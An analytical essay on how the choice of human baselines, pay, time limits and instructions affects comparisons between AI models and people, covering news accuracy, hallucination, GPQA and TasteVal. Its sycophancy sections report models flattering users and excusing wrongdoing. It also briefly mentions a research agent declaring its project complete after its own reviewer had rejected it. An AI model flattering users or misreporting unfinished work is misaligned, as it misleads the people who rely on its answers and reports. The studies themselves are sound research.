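The same paper includes a comparison with people who were trying to do the task well. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science answered multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. They had about a week for each set of 20 questions and could use the internet and their institutions' journal subscriptions. They earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on how well they did. The researchers asked them not to use chatbots but could not enforce this.

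The biologists got 67.7 percent of the questions right and PaperQA2 got 66.0 percent, which was not a significant difference. The claim of "superhuman" performance refers to precision, the share of correct answers among the questions each side chose to answer. PaperQA2's precision was 85.2 percent and the biologists' was 73.8 percent.

| Out of 100 questions (approximate) | Right | Wrong | Declined |
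|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Biologists | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 made about half as many false statements as the biologists because it declined more often. That is an advantage for someone who will act on the answers. But the biologists earned a bonus for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so an unsure biologist could expect to earn more by guessing than by declining. With a penalty for wrong answers, their precision might have been higher even if they knew no more about biology.

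Skarlinski and colleagues also had to discard some human answers from a later round. Several participants had scored above 90 percent on questions for which earlier participants had averaged 66.3 percent. Some of the questions were on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and other sites had copied them, so a Google search now returned the answers. Leaks like this usually help the model, as in forecasting tests on past events, but this one helped the people, since they could use Google and PaperQA2 did not.

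### AI answers about the news

In its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, states that AI assistants misrepresent news content "45% of the time". The full report, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), supports a narrower claim.

In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any slant added by the assistant. They found a significant problem on at least one of these criteria in 45 percent of the answers.

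The most common problem was sourcing, at 31 percent, which included answers that gave no source. Only 20 percent had a significant problem with accuracy. An answer that gives the right death toll without a link can therefore count toward the 45 percent, although it doesn't misrepresent anything. The total also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with about 34 percent for the other three assistants together.

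Some of the mistakes were still striking. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May three of the assistants told some of the broadcasters that he was the current pope. Copilot did this in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

The study had no comparison group of people doing the same task as the assistants. The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer, but every answer they rated came from AI. The broadcasters could have asked some of their staff to answer the same 30 questions in ten minutes each, and mixed those answers in with the rest. If the staff's answers had significant problems 5 percent of the time, the assistants' 45 percent would look terrible. If the staff's rate were 35 percent, the assistants' rate would look much less bad, and the broadcasters might have wondered whether the criteria were too strict.

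A study without a human comparison group can still compare models with each other and show where they fail. Not counting sourcing problems, 47 percent of the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Such differences are useful to developers and show how much the overall figure depends on the choice of questions.

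The choice of questions also affects comparisons over time. The share of BBC-rated answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in a study of responses from December 2024 to 37 percent in this one. But the broadcasters had to choose the new questions further in advance, so fewer of them were about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

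### How often newspapers get things wrong

The EBU and BBC write that all media organizations make "occasional errors" of the same types, but research on newspapers suggests that the errors are more than occasional. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes an American study, published in 2005, in which Maier sent stories from 14 newspapers to people who had been sources for them and asked them to mark any errors. Of the 3,287 stories returned, 48 percent had at least one factual error, such as a wrong name or a misquotation. According to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, the share rose to 61 percent when errors of judgment were included, such as an exaggerated story or a missing fact.

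People who read about themselves may be unusually quick to complain, but that can't explain all the errors they report. When researchers in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items themselves, they found errors in 29.

This study and the broadcasters' study measured different things, so the lower figures for AI assistants (45 against 61, and 20 against 48) don't show that they are more accurate than newspapers.

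| | AI answers, 2025 | US newspaper stories, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Journalists | The story's own sources |
| What counted | Problems that could seriously affect the answer | Any error, even a misspelling |
| Task | Answer a question, mostly from published material | Report the news |
| Inaccurate | 20% | 48% |
| Any problem counted | 45% | 61% |

Changing how serious a problem must be to count could by itself reverse the ranking of newspapers and AI answers. The newspapers' sources gave factual errors an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), so many of these errors would not have counted as significant in the broadcasters' study. Including answers that the journalists rated as having "some issues" raises the share of AI answers with a problem from 45 to 81 percent.

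The measured error rate for quotations depends on who judges them. The journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12 percent of the AI answers that contained quotations, while sources reported a misquotation in 21 percent of the American stories. But the journalists compared each quotation with the article that the assistant cited, and the sources compared it with what they remembered saying. If a newspaper misquotes a mayor and an assistant copies the quotation exactly, the journalists would find no error in the assistant's answer, but the mayor could report one in the newspaper's story. Sources and reporters also often disagree about whether something is an error.

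Length also affects how reliable a text looks. If 2 percent of all claims are wrong, whoever makes them, a short answer with 10 claims has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a news story with 35 claims has a 51 percent chance. The story looks almost three times as unreliable, although its writer was just as careful. Counting individual facts, as SAFE does, would avoid this problem.

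Another reason not to subtract one rate from the other is that the two kinds of error partly add up for people who read assistants' answers about current events. Much of the information in those answers comes from news stories, so readers can get the reporter's mistakes as well as the assistant's.

The EBU and BBC also argue that media organizations have robust processes for correcting their errors. Maier's later research on American newspapers gives some reason to doubt this. The Wilson Quarterly reports that no newspaper in the research corrected more than 4.2 percent of its flawed articles, and that 130 sources asked for corrections but only four appeared. These figures are about two decades old and do not cover public broadcasters, which may do better. A fair comparison of AI assistants and newsrooms would have to count both the errors each makes and the errors each corrects.

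### Do models hallucinate less than people?

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", but "in more surprising ways". To hallucinate here means to make something up and present it as true. BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, a repost of TechCrunch's report, also quotes him as saying that the answer depends on how you measure it. He was arguing that hallucinations would not stop AI from reaching human-level intelligence. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he made the claim at two events, and describes it as applying at least to "well-defined factual settings".

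Amodei did not specify which people he meant, and the answer could easily differ between a stranger in a bar and a reference librarian. To test his claim, researchers would have to give a model and a stated group of people the same questions, the same access to search engines, and the same reward for answering "I don't know". They would then count false statements per question and per claim, and record how confidently each was made. They would also need to report how many questions the model and the people each answered correctly, because a model could avoid false statements by declining every question.

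Counting errors would not test the claim about surprising errors. A reader may know to double-check the date when a person gives the wrong year for a treaty, but may not think to check whether the treaty exists when a model invents one and lists its signatories. Researchers could measure this by asking readers to find the errors in both sets of answers and comparing how many they miss in each.

PaperQA2's test with the biologists comes fairly close to this design, and its result supports Amodei: the system gave about 12 false answers per 100 questions, and the biologists gave about 24. But only nine people took part, they had a reason to guess, and PaperQA2 is a specialized search system. Skarlinski and colleagues expected a model like GPT-4 to hallucinate at a high rate if it wrote the gene articles without such a system.

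A more recent comparison, however, favors human writers. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The texts included very long documents and European laws in 24 languages. Four automatic methods, including SAFE, split the summaries into claims and checked them against outside sources. The human summaries scored higher on all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average.

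The human summaries came from existing datasets, which could have made them look more accurate than they were. If a summary is already online, a search to check one of its claims may return the summary itself as evidence. However, Liu and colleagues also commissioned new summaries, and these had a larger lead over the models in human ratings of faithfulness than the existing ones had.

The result also depended on what counted as a hallucination. On one of the five datasets, which consists of science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the text being summarized, but above it when they used outside sources. A science writer may explain, for example, that enzymes speed up chemical reactions. This is true, but if the research paper doesn't mention it, a check against the paper alone counts it as a hallucination.

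## Flattering advice: strangers on Reddit as the comparison

When people ask chatbots about personal conflicts, the main worry is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Readers can't look up whether a man was wrong to leave his friend's wedding over the seating plan, as they could look up whether a treaty exists.

Sycophancy counts as an epistemic failure because a sycophantic model makes claims such as "you did nothing wrong" to suit the person asking, whatever the evidence. The user may then become surer of something false. A model can change its answer without being sycophantic. If the wedding guest adds that the plan put him beside a man who once attacked him, the model should take that into account. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes separating such reasonable changes from sycophantic ones as a central difficulty of this research.

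Flattery can also be hard to notice. One user asked whether it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Models rarely told users they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language instead (Stanford, 2026).

### How often models and people approved

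The best-known comparison with people is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). It tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, on three sets of texts.

| Texts | Human answers | People approved | Models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | Mostly top-voted Reddit comments | 39% | 87% |
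| 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts | The forum's verdict that the poster was in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | None | Not measured | 47% |

According to the abstract, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, although the wording suggests a rate one and a half times as high. On the advice questions, the models' rate was 48 points higher than people's, which made it more than twice as high.

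For the advice questions and the harmful actions, GPT-4o sorted each answer into one of four groups: explicit approval of what the user had done or planned, explicit disapproval, implicit approval, or neutral. The published rates count only the explicit answers, with good reason, since two human annotators agreed on 84 percent of the explicit labels but on only 49 percent when they used all four. However, the rates therefore leave out most of the answers. The following shares for the advice questions are calculated from counts in the 2025 preprint of the same title.

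| Share of all answers | People | Models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 12% | 25% |
| Explicit disapproval | 19% | 3% |
| Implicit approval or neutral | 68% | 72% |

The models approved twice as often as people did, but the larger difference is that they hardly ever disapproved. If they had disapproved as often as people did, with their approvals unchanged, their published rate would have been about 57 percent instead of 87.

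As The Decoder reports, even the least sycophantic model far exceeded the human rate in the published figures. But that model, Mistral-7B, explicitly approved in only 11 percent of all its answers, slightly less often than people did. When the researchers also counted implicit approval, every model approved more often than people did, although annotators often disagreed about what was implicit.

### Who wrote the human answers

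The humans in the advice comparison were almost all strangers on Reddit. Of the 3,027 questions, 1,847 came from a forum for practical tips, 983 from one about relationships and 158 from one for general advice. Professional advice columnists answered the other 39.

The researchers used the comment with the most votes for nearly all of the Reddit questions. The human rate of 39 percent therefore comes from the answers that readers liked best, which may be blunter or funnier than a typical comment. Most of the voters were also onlookers, so a comment that tells someone "you're not just selfish, you're deluded" can get many votes even if the person who asked hates it.

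Nobody answered the statements about harmful actions, which the researchers had taken from longer posts. In one, a student considers copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. A model that helps with this has made a mistake whatever people would have said, so the absolute standard is enough to judge it. But without human answers for comparison, the 47 percent can't show that models are worse than people.

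### A human rate of zero

The conflict posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the verdict was that the poster was in the wrong. This selection set the human approval rate at 0 percent, however lenient the forum usually is.

The first version of *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of sycophancy by several of the same researchers, shows the effect of this choice. It also included 2,000 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster. On average, eight models cleared 44 percent of the posters the forum had blamed, but they also blamed 25 percent of those it had cleared. The next table applies these two error rates to other mixes of posts.

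| Posts where the forum blamed the poster | Forum clears | Models clear | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 44% | +44 |
| 75% | 25% | 52% | +27 |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 25% | 75% | 67% | −8 |
| None | 100% | 75% | −25 |

The models look more lenient than the forum only if the forum blamed more than about 36 percent of the posters. As with the choice of abstracts in the study of science summaries, the choice of posts can determine whether models or people do better. *ELEPHANT* cites earlier work that found the forum clears posters disproportionately often, so these models might have seemed harsher than people on an ordinary sample of its posts.

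The models could blame as many posters as the forum did and still judge poorly. If the forum blamed 36 percent of posters, the models would wrongly clear about 16 of every 100 posters and wrongly blame another 16. The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o cleared 52 percent of the posters whom the forum blamed and blamed only 5 percent of those the forum cleared, so it would be more lenient overall unless the forum blamed very few posters. Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared 18 percent of the posters whom the forum blamed and blamed 47 percent of those the forum cleared, so it would be more lenient only if the forum blamed at least 72 percent of posters.

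The zero also does not reflect disagreement among commenters. Suppose that all commenters blame the poster in half of the 2,000 posts, and 60 percent blame the poster in the other half. The forum's verdict goes against every poster, but the average commenter clears 20 percent of them. A model that clears 51 percent would be 51 percentage points more lenient than the verdicts and 31 points more lenient than the average commenter.

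### A standard of judgment or typical behavior

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who doubted that highly rated comments and expert answers show how people deal with each other in real life. "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically," Meng wrote (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

The researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right baseline depends on a chatbot's intended role, and that any single baseline is imperfect because users treat chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders all at once. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. They added that the findings held when they used crowd workers' judgments instead of those of Reddit users.

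Reddit verdicts are a defensible standard of judgment because someone who asks "was I wrong?" often wants to know what an impartial outsider would think, and a forum's consensus is a reasonable estimate of that. The forum's users hear only one side, and the verdicts reflect the norms of a mostly Western group. Even so, chance is not a good enough explanation for a model departing from the consensus in half of these cases.

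The Reddit reply does not show that people usually tell each other such truths. The models cleared 51 percent of the posters whom the forum had blamed, which is an error rate measured against the forum's verdicts. Writing that "models approve in 51 percent of cases and humans in 0 percent" makes this sound like a comparison of two kinds of adviser, but nobody measured how often a human adviser would have approved. The check with crowd workers eases the worry that Reddit users have unusual values, but crowd workers are also strangers with nothing to lose by being frank.

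### Asking about both sides of a conflict

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the test, includes a part that does not need a human approval rate. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which the forum had judged the poster not at fault and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. A model that tells both narrators they are not at fault is siding with whoever is asking, whatever its moral views.

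On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48 percent of pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude and Gemini, 22 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Llama-3-8B. This test gives stronger evidence of sycophancy than the comparison with the forum, because a model with unusual but consistent values would pass it.

*ELEPHANT* states that humans would endorse only one side of a conflict. That is likely true of someone who knows that both stories describe the same quarrel, but the models saw each story separately. If people read only the mother's or only the daughter's account of an argument, they might clear whoever wrote it. Researchers could test this by giving the two versions to different groups of people.

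The rewriting also removed important details from 52 percent of the posts, according to *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026). If the rewritten story leaves out what the narrator did wrong, clearing the narrator may be the right answer. Using only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but a substantial amount remained.

*ELEPHANT* also scores models on whether they validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept the assumptions in a question. On the advice questions, models validated feelings in 72 percent of answers, while people did so in 22 percent. Validation is not always an error, because a user's anger may be understandable. Accepting a false assumption is closer to an epistemic failure, but the gap was smaller, with models accepting assumptions in 88 percent of answers and people in 60 percent.

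A further 3,777 statements, such as "I still believe he was my soulmate", had no human replies, so the researchers used a baseline of 50 percent, as if people accepted the assumptions in them at random. The models accepted 86 percent, 36 points more. The researchers also report the gap with a baseline of zero, which is 86 points, and leave the choice of baseline to the reader.

### Whom the user would otherwise ask

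Few people who tell a chatbot about a fight with their sister would otherwise have posted about it on Reddit. Cheng, Lee and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI model instead of a person about something serious. For many of them, the alternative was probably a friend or a parent.

Friends might flatter more than strangers do, because they like the person asking and will see them again. But they may also know the other people in the dispute and remember earlier fights. *ELEPHANT* argues that friends have to consider how their advice affects everyone involved, which discourages excessive validation. In their reply to Meng, the researchers leave open whether people close to the user would differ from the models more or less than strangers do. Until someone measures this, the studies can't show whether a chatbot flatters more than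 a friend does.

Paid advisers also differ from one another. An advice columnist writes for thousands of readers as well as the person with the problem, so a sharp answer is part of the job. A therapist might ask questions instead of ruling on who was right. The coding in the *Science* study would probably classify many such responses as neutral and exclude them, making it a poor way to compare a chatbot with a therapist.

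Without a chatbot, some users would have asked nobody, perhaps because they were ashamed. For them, the useful comparison is between how they see the conflict after talking to the chatbot and how they would have seen it alone.

### What flattery does to the user

The experiments in the *Science* paper come close to that question but don't answer it. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

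According to the preprint, the other version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point difference is therefore between a flattering model and a critical one, not a neutral one. Some of it may come from criticism that made people doubt themselves, and the study had no group that received no advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval.

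In another experiment, 801 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read an AI-written reply. Those who believed a person had written it trusted it more, but flattery changed both groups' views of the conflict about equally. A flattering friend could therefore do similar harm, which makes it more important to know how often friends flatter.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without receiving any advice. They judged the chatbot more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Donations did not differ between the groups.

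This supports the finding that chatbots seem more flattering than people, with live advisers as the human comparison instead of top-voted comments. But the advisers were strangers, and the study measured how sycophantic they seemed to participants, not how often they approved of something they shouldn't have. An adviser also has less to flatter in a decision about a donation than in a quarrel where the user may have behaved badly.

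### Newer models and ordinary chat windows

All 11 models in *ELEPHANT* and the *Science* study date from 2025 or earlier, and sycophancy seems to vary with how developers train a model. Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, cleared both narrators in 49 percent of pairs, compared with 66 percent for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 cleared both about half as often as GPT-4o, but approved as often as GPT-4o on the advice questions.

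Researchers usually question models through an API, a connection meant for software, while most users type into a website or an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two using 1,000 of *ELEPHANT*'s conflict posts and 1,000 of its pairs, and found that the results can differ. So the published scores for a model such as GPT-4o, which the researchers tested through the API, may be too high or too low for the chatbot that people ask about their quarrels.

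## Time limits, pay and instructions

People's scores can vary with the time they have, the money they earn and the guidance they receive. In most of the disputes so far, several of these conditions differed at once. For example, the doctors whom Nori and colleagues compared with DxO worked without reference books and had a reason to hurry. Studies that vary one condition at a time better show how much each one matters.

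### Why the winner can depend on the time limit

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, which compares human experts with AI agents on AI research tasks. An agent is a model that can run programs and work through many steps by itself. The best agents outscored the experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better than the agents with longer time limits.

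A reversal like this happens when agents make quick progress and then stall, while experts start slowly but keep improving. In the following invented example, an expert spends the first hour reading and then gains 10 points an hour. The agent can find improvements worth 50 points in total, and each hour it finds half of what remains.

| Hours | Agent's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 |
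| 2 | 38 | 10 |
| 4 | 47 | 30 |
| 6 | 49 | 50 |
| 8 | 50 | 70 |

The expert overtakes the agent just before six hours. Doubling the agent's speed would hardly change this, because the agent would still run out of improvements at 50 points. If the agent could find improvements worth 70 points, the expert would need almost eight hours to overtake it.

The result also depends on how an agent divides its time. It can spend eight hours on one long attempt, or make four two-hour attempts and keep the best. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) notes that RE-Bench found the best number of attempts depends on the agent. *Infrathon* (2026) tested this with newer models on six tasks to make AI software more efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with several short attempts on three tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did better with one long attempt on all six. A tester who allows only one long attempt may therefore underestimate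 some agents. A person can't start afresh in the same way, because they remember their earlier attempts.

Newer models keep improving their results for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same eight AI research problems, with 40 hours of computing time per attempt. After hour 30, 21 percent of GPT-5's runs improved their result, compared with 43 percent of runs by the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The best model, Opus 5.5, used its computing time at least twice as efficiently as the experts' best attempts, both in the first 10 hours and over all 40.

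Unlike the experts in RE-Bench, these experts did not overtake the best model, though the different tasks may partly explain this. The 10-hour result may also be unfair to the experts, because they had planned for 40 hours and might have chosen quicker experiments under a shorter limit.

Giving people and models the same time limit doesn't ensure that both use all of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents working on long research projects each stopped before spending half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. People may also stop early, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks testers to report how long participants spent on a typical question as well as how long they were allowed.

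### Specialists and web searches on GPQA

More time doesn't always make up for a lack of training. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

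Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, the non-specialists knew or found about 12 percent of the answers, and the specialists about 53 percent. That gap is larger than the gap between their raw scores.

The specialists' score rises to 74 percent when clear mistakes that they recognized in retrospect are discounted, according to labindex, an online catalog of AI benchmarks. These mistakes make up between a quarter and a third of the specialists' errors, depending on whether they are counted as correct answers or left out. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead describes the discounted items as flawed questions, which would put the fault in the test rather than in the specialists' answers.

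The 74 percent figure is probably closer to what the specialists know, but 65 percent is the fairer comparison for a model's raw score, which also counts slips as errors. To use the higher figure, a tester would have to let the model review its wrong answers too, and discount the mistakes it recognized.

Reports on current models usually use GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Its developers kept questions that both specialists had answered correctly and most non-specialists had answered wrongly. This selection raises the specialists' score and lowers the non-specialists'. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the human scores on Diamond as 65 percent for specialists and 34 percent for non-specialists, but these figures come from the full set.

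labindex puts the specialists' score on Diamond at 81.3 percent. It would be 100 percent if both specialists had answered every question correctly at first, so the developers probably also accepted some answers that a specialist later corrected. The top models scored 93 to 94 percent in June 2026, so they beat the specialists by any of these figures. When the test was new, the choice of people mattered more. GPT-4 scored 39 percent, slightly better than the non-specialists with web access and far worse than the specialists.

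### Paying for correct answers

Paying people for correct answers seems to raise their accuracy, but perhaps only slightly. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer questions with and without a chatbot, compared two pilot experiments. The first, with 100 participants, offered no reward for correct answers, and the second did. The rewarded group had higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 combinations of math dataset, chatbot and way of answering.

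If pay had no effect and the 27 comparisons were independent, at least 19 would favor the paid group about 3 percent of the time. But the comparisons were not independent, because the same people contributed to more than one. In 18 of the 27, participants also had a chatbot's help, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how much pay would raise the scores of people working alone. Pay probably helps more on tasks that require care, such as counting the zeros in a table, than on tasks that require knowledge people lack, such as organic chemistry.

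Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tried offering money to models. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros and copying distorted text. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each version of the prompt. Average accuracy was 68.1 percent when the models were told there was no payment and 68.6 percent when they were promised $0.50 for each correct answer. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either.

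Each average covers 3,680 answers, and the two prompts differ by only about 18 correct answers. The margin of error is roughly two percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with a small effect but not a large one. No model received any money, so the experiment tests only whether the promise of money changes the answers.

Comparing a model with unpaid people can be misleading because the people's scores partly reflect their motivation. Suppose a person scores 90 percent when trying hard and 75 percent when bored, while a model scores 80 percent whether or not the prompt mentions money. The model outscores the person by 5 points if the person is unpaid and bored, but trails by 10 if good pay makes the person try hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks testers to report how they motivated participants and warns that an artificially low human baseline can make a model seem more dangerous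 than it is.

Many models can spend more or less computation on a problem, and the tester often chooses how much. This makes a further claim by Belotti and colleagues too strong. They argue that models always exert maximum effort, because a model's architecture fixes how it processes each query. Yet they chose the "high" reasoning setting where they could. They also capped each response, including any reasoning, at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and counted longer ones as wrong.

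A model's reasoning setting can greatly affect its score. On Jaffe and Sherburn's scale, where 1 means using computing time as efficiently as the experts' best attempts, Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 on its low setting and 1.29 on its highest. A fair test therefore requires choosing the model's setting carefully, as well as giving people a reason to try.

People who are paid to do tasks online can have a chatbot do the work. Belotti and colleagues calculate that at $0.25 per correct answer, someone who had GPT-5.4 do 20 rounds of a typical task would keep $3.92 after paying for the model. The "human" baseline would then partly measure GPT-5.4. It is much harder to use a chatbot in a supervised room, like the one where people solved the ARC puzzles.

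### Instructions, examples and practice

People often get instructions and practice before a test, while a model may get only the question. A 2022 study of nested sentences by Lakretz and colleagues, which Millière and Rathkopf discuss, had this problem. When Lampinen gave models a few worked examples in 2023, the models no longer did worse than people, even on sentences more deeply nested than any in the human test.

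*Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) shows how much examples can help. One test sentence is "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy," and the correct answer to "Who hit who?" is that the driver hit the student. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on questions like this one.

| Nested clauses | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
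| 3 | 38.5% | 90% |
| 4 | 19.5% | 84.5% |

The examples must have done more than show GPT-4 the answer format, because it already got every one-clause question right without them. They could have taught it a shortcut, since the answer always used the two nouns just before the first verb. Hardt therefore also asked about the next verb, where this shortcut fails. For sentences with two nested clauses, five examples still raised GPT-4's accuracy from 16.5 to 90.5 percent.

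Examples don't help every model, however. With five of them, Llama 3 70B did worse at every level of nesting.

It is also unclear how many examples would match a person's practice session. On Hardt's harder question with four nested clauses, GPT-4 scored 0 percent without examples, 41 percent with five and 84 percent with 25, but its score fell to 69 percent with 30. A tester could reach very different conclusions about the same model by choosing a different number of examples.

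Confusion about the task can also look like a lack of ability. In a 2-back memory test, the person or model sees a series of items and must notice when one matches the item two places earlier. Hu and Lewis tested several open models in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) and found that poor scores came at least partly from failing to understand the task or keep following it. Researchers had previously taken GPT-3.5's poor results on harder versions of the test as a sign of limited working memory, like that of humans.

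People's results also depend on instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) gave participants helpful or misleading instructions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Compared with a sample that included experienced participants, people who had never taken part in language-processing studies did better with helpful instructions and much worse with misleading ones. Experienced crowd workers may partly ignore instructions and do the task they remember, so they are a poor choice for testing how well people follow a new prompt.

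A simple way to match instructions is to give people and models the same text, as Guiomar, Torre and colleagues did in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026). In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time and the others show red half the time. Players have between 2 and 15 tries to work out which button is different. The researchers recruited 50 people for a live competition, which probably helped motivate them. People found the right button in about 61 percent of games, close to the best models, while the best possible strategy would succeed in 67.8 percent. The interfaces still differed, since people used a graphical version that accepted only available buttons, while models typed their choices and could pick an unavailable one.

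Instructions can also matter more when people have time to use them. In the picture test by Kang and colleagues, seeing the question before the picture raised accuracy by 5.2 points when people could look for as long as they liked, but by only 1.8 points when the picture appeared for 80 milliseconds. The number of answer choices had a larger effect. On items that originally had more than two options, people scored 16 to 21 points lower with all the options than with only two, so a model and a person need the same answer choices as well as the same question.

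### Matched conditions in TasteVal

*TasteVal* matches many of these conditions. It measures how well a person or model designs experiments for a given AI research problem and learns from the results. People and models describe their experiments to the same coding agent, so that programming skill doesn't decide the outcome. The agent writes and runs the code without being told who sent the request. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one processor or 120 hours overall, and time spent thinking doesn't count toward the 40.

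Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford. Before starting, the experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review. At that stage they knew the problem only in general terms. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

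The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing time people and models need to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5's average multiplier was 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but its final results were about 14 percent better than the experts' best, on a scale that starts from a deliberately weak solution. Both figures are accurate, but the model's advantage looks larger when measured by computing time than by final results.

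Some conditions still differed. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The cost of one expert attempt would have paid for about 32 attempts by the model.

The experts also seem to have needed practice with the format. An automated monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, usually because they left out necessary details, compared with fewer than one for the leading models. The experts' rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last 10 hours of computing time than in the first 10. Rejected descriptions used no computing time, so the rejections may not have lowered the experts' scores much, but a practice task would have removed the doubt about whether unfamiliarity with the format affected them.

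The instructions may also matter. In a separate experiment with four of the tasks, the researchers did not tell Opus 5.0 how they would score its work, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant because there were so few tasks. The experts in the baseline had received the scoring rules, so the lower figure comes from comparing a model without the rules to people who had them. Experts would probably also do worse without the rules, but the study did not test this.

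### The best attempt or the average attempt

Taking the best human attempt on each task gives a higher baseline than the average expert, and can give a higher one than the best single expert. In this invented example, three experts work on the same three problems.

| | Dana | Emil | Fay | Average | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Problem 2 | 75 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 75 |
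| Problem 3 | 55 | 85 | 70 | 70 | 85 |
| Mean | 57 | 58 | 65 | 60 | 80 |

A model that averages 70 has a higher average than any of the three experts, but it is 10 points below the best-attempt baseline of 80. No single expert averaged 80, because a different person did best on each problem.

The best-attempt baseline also rises with the number of experts, even if the added experts are no better than the first ones. A larger group is more likely to include someone unusually skilled or someone who has a lucky idea. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of two attempts will average about 71, the best of three about 77 and the best of six about 85.

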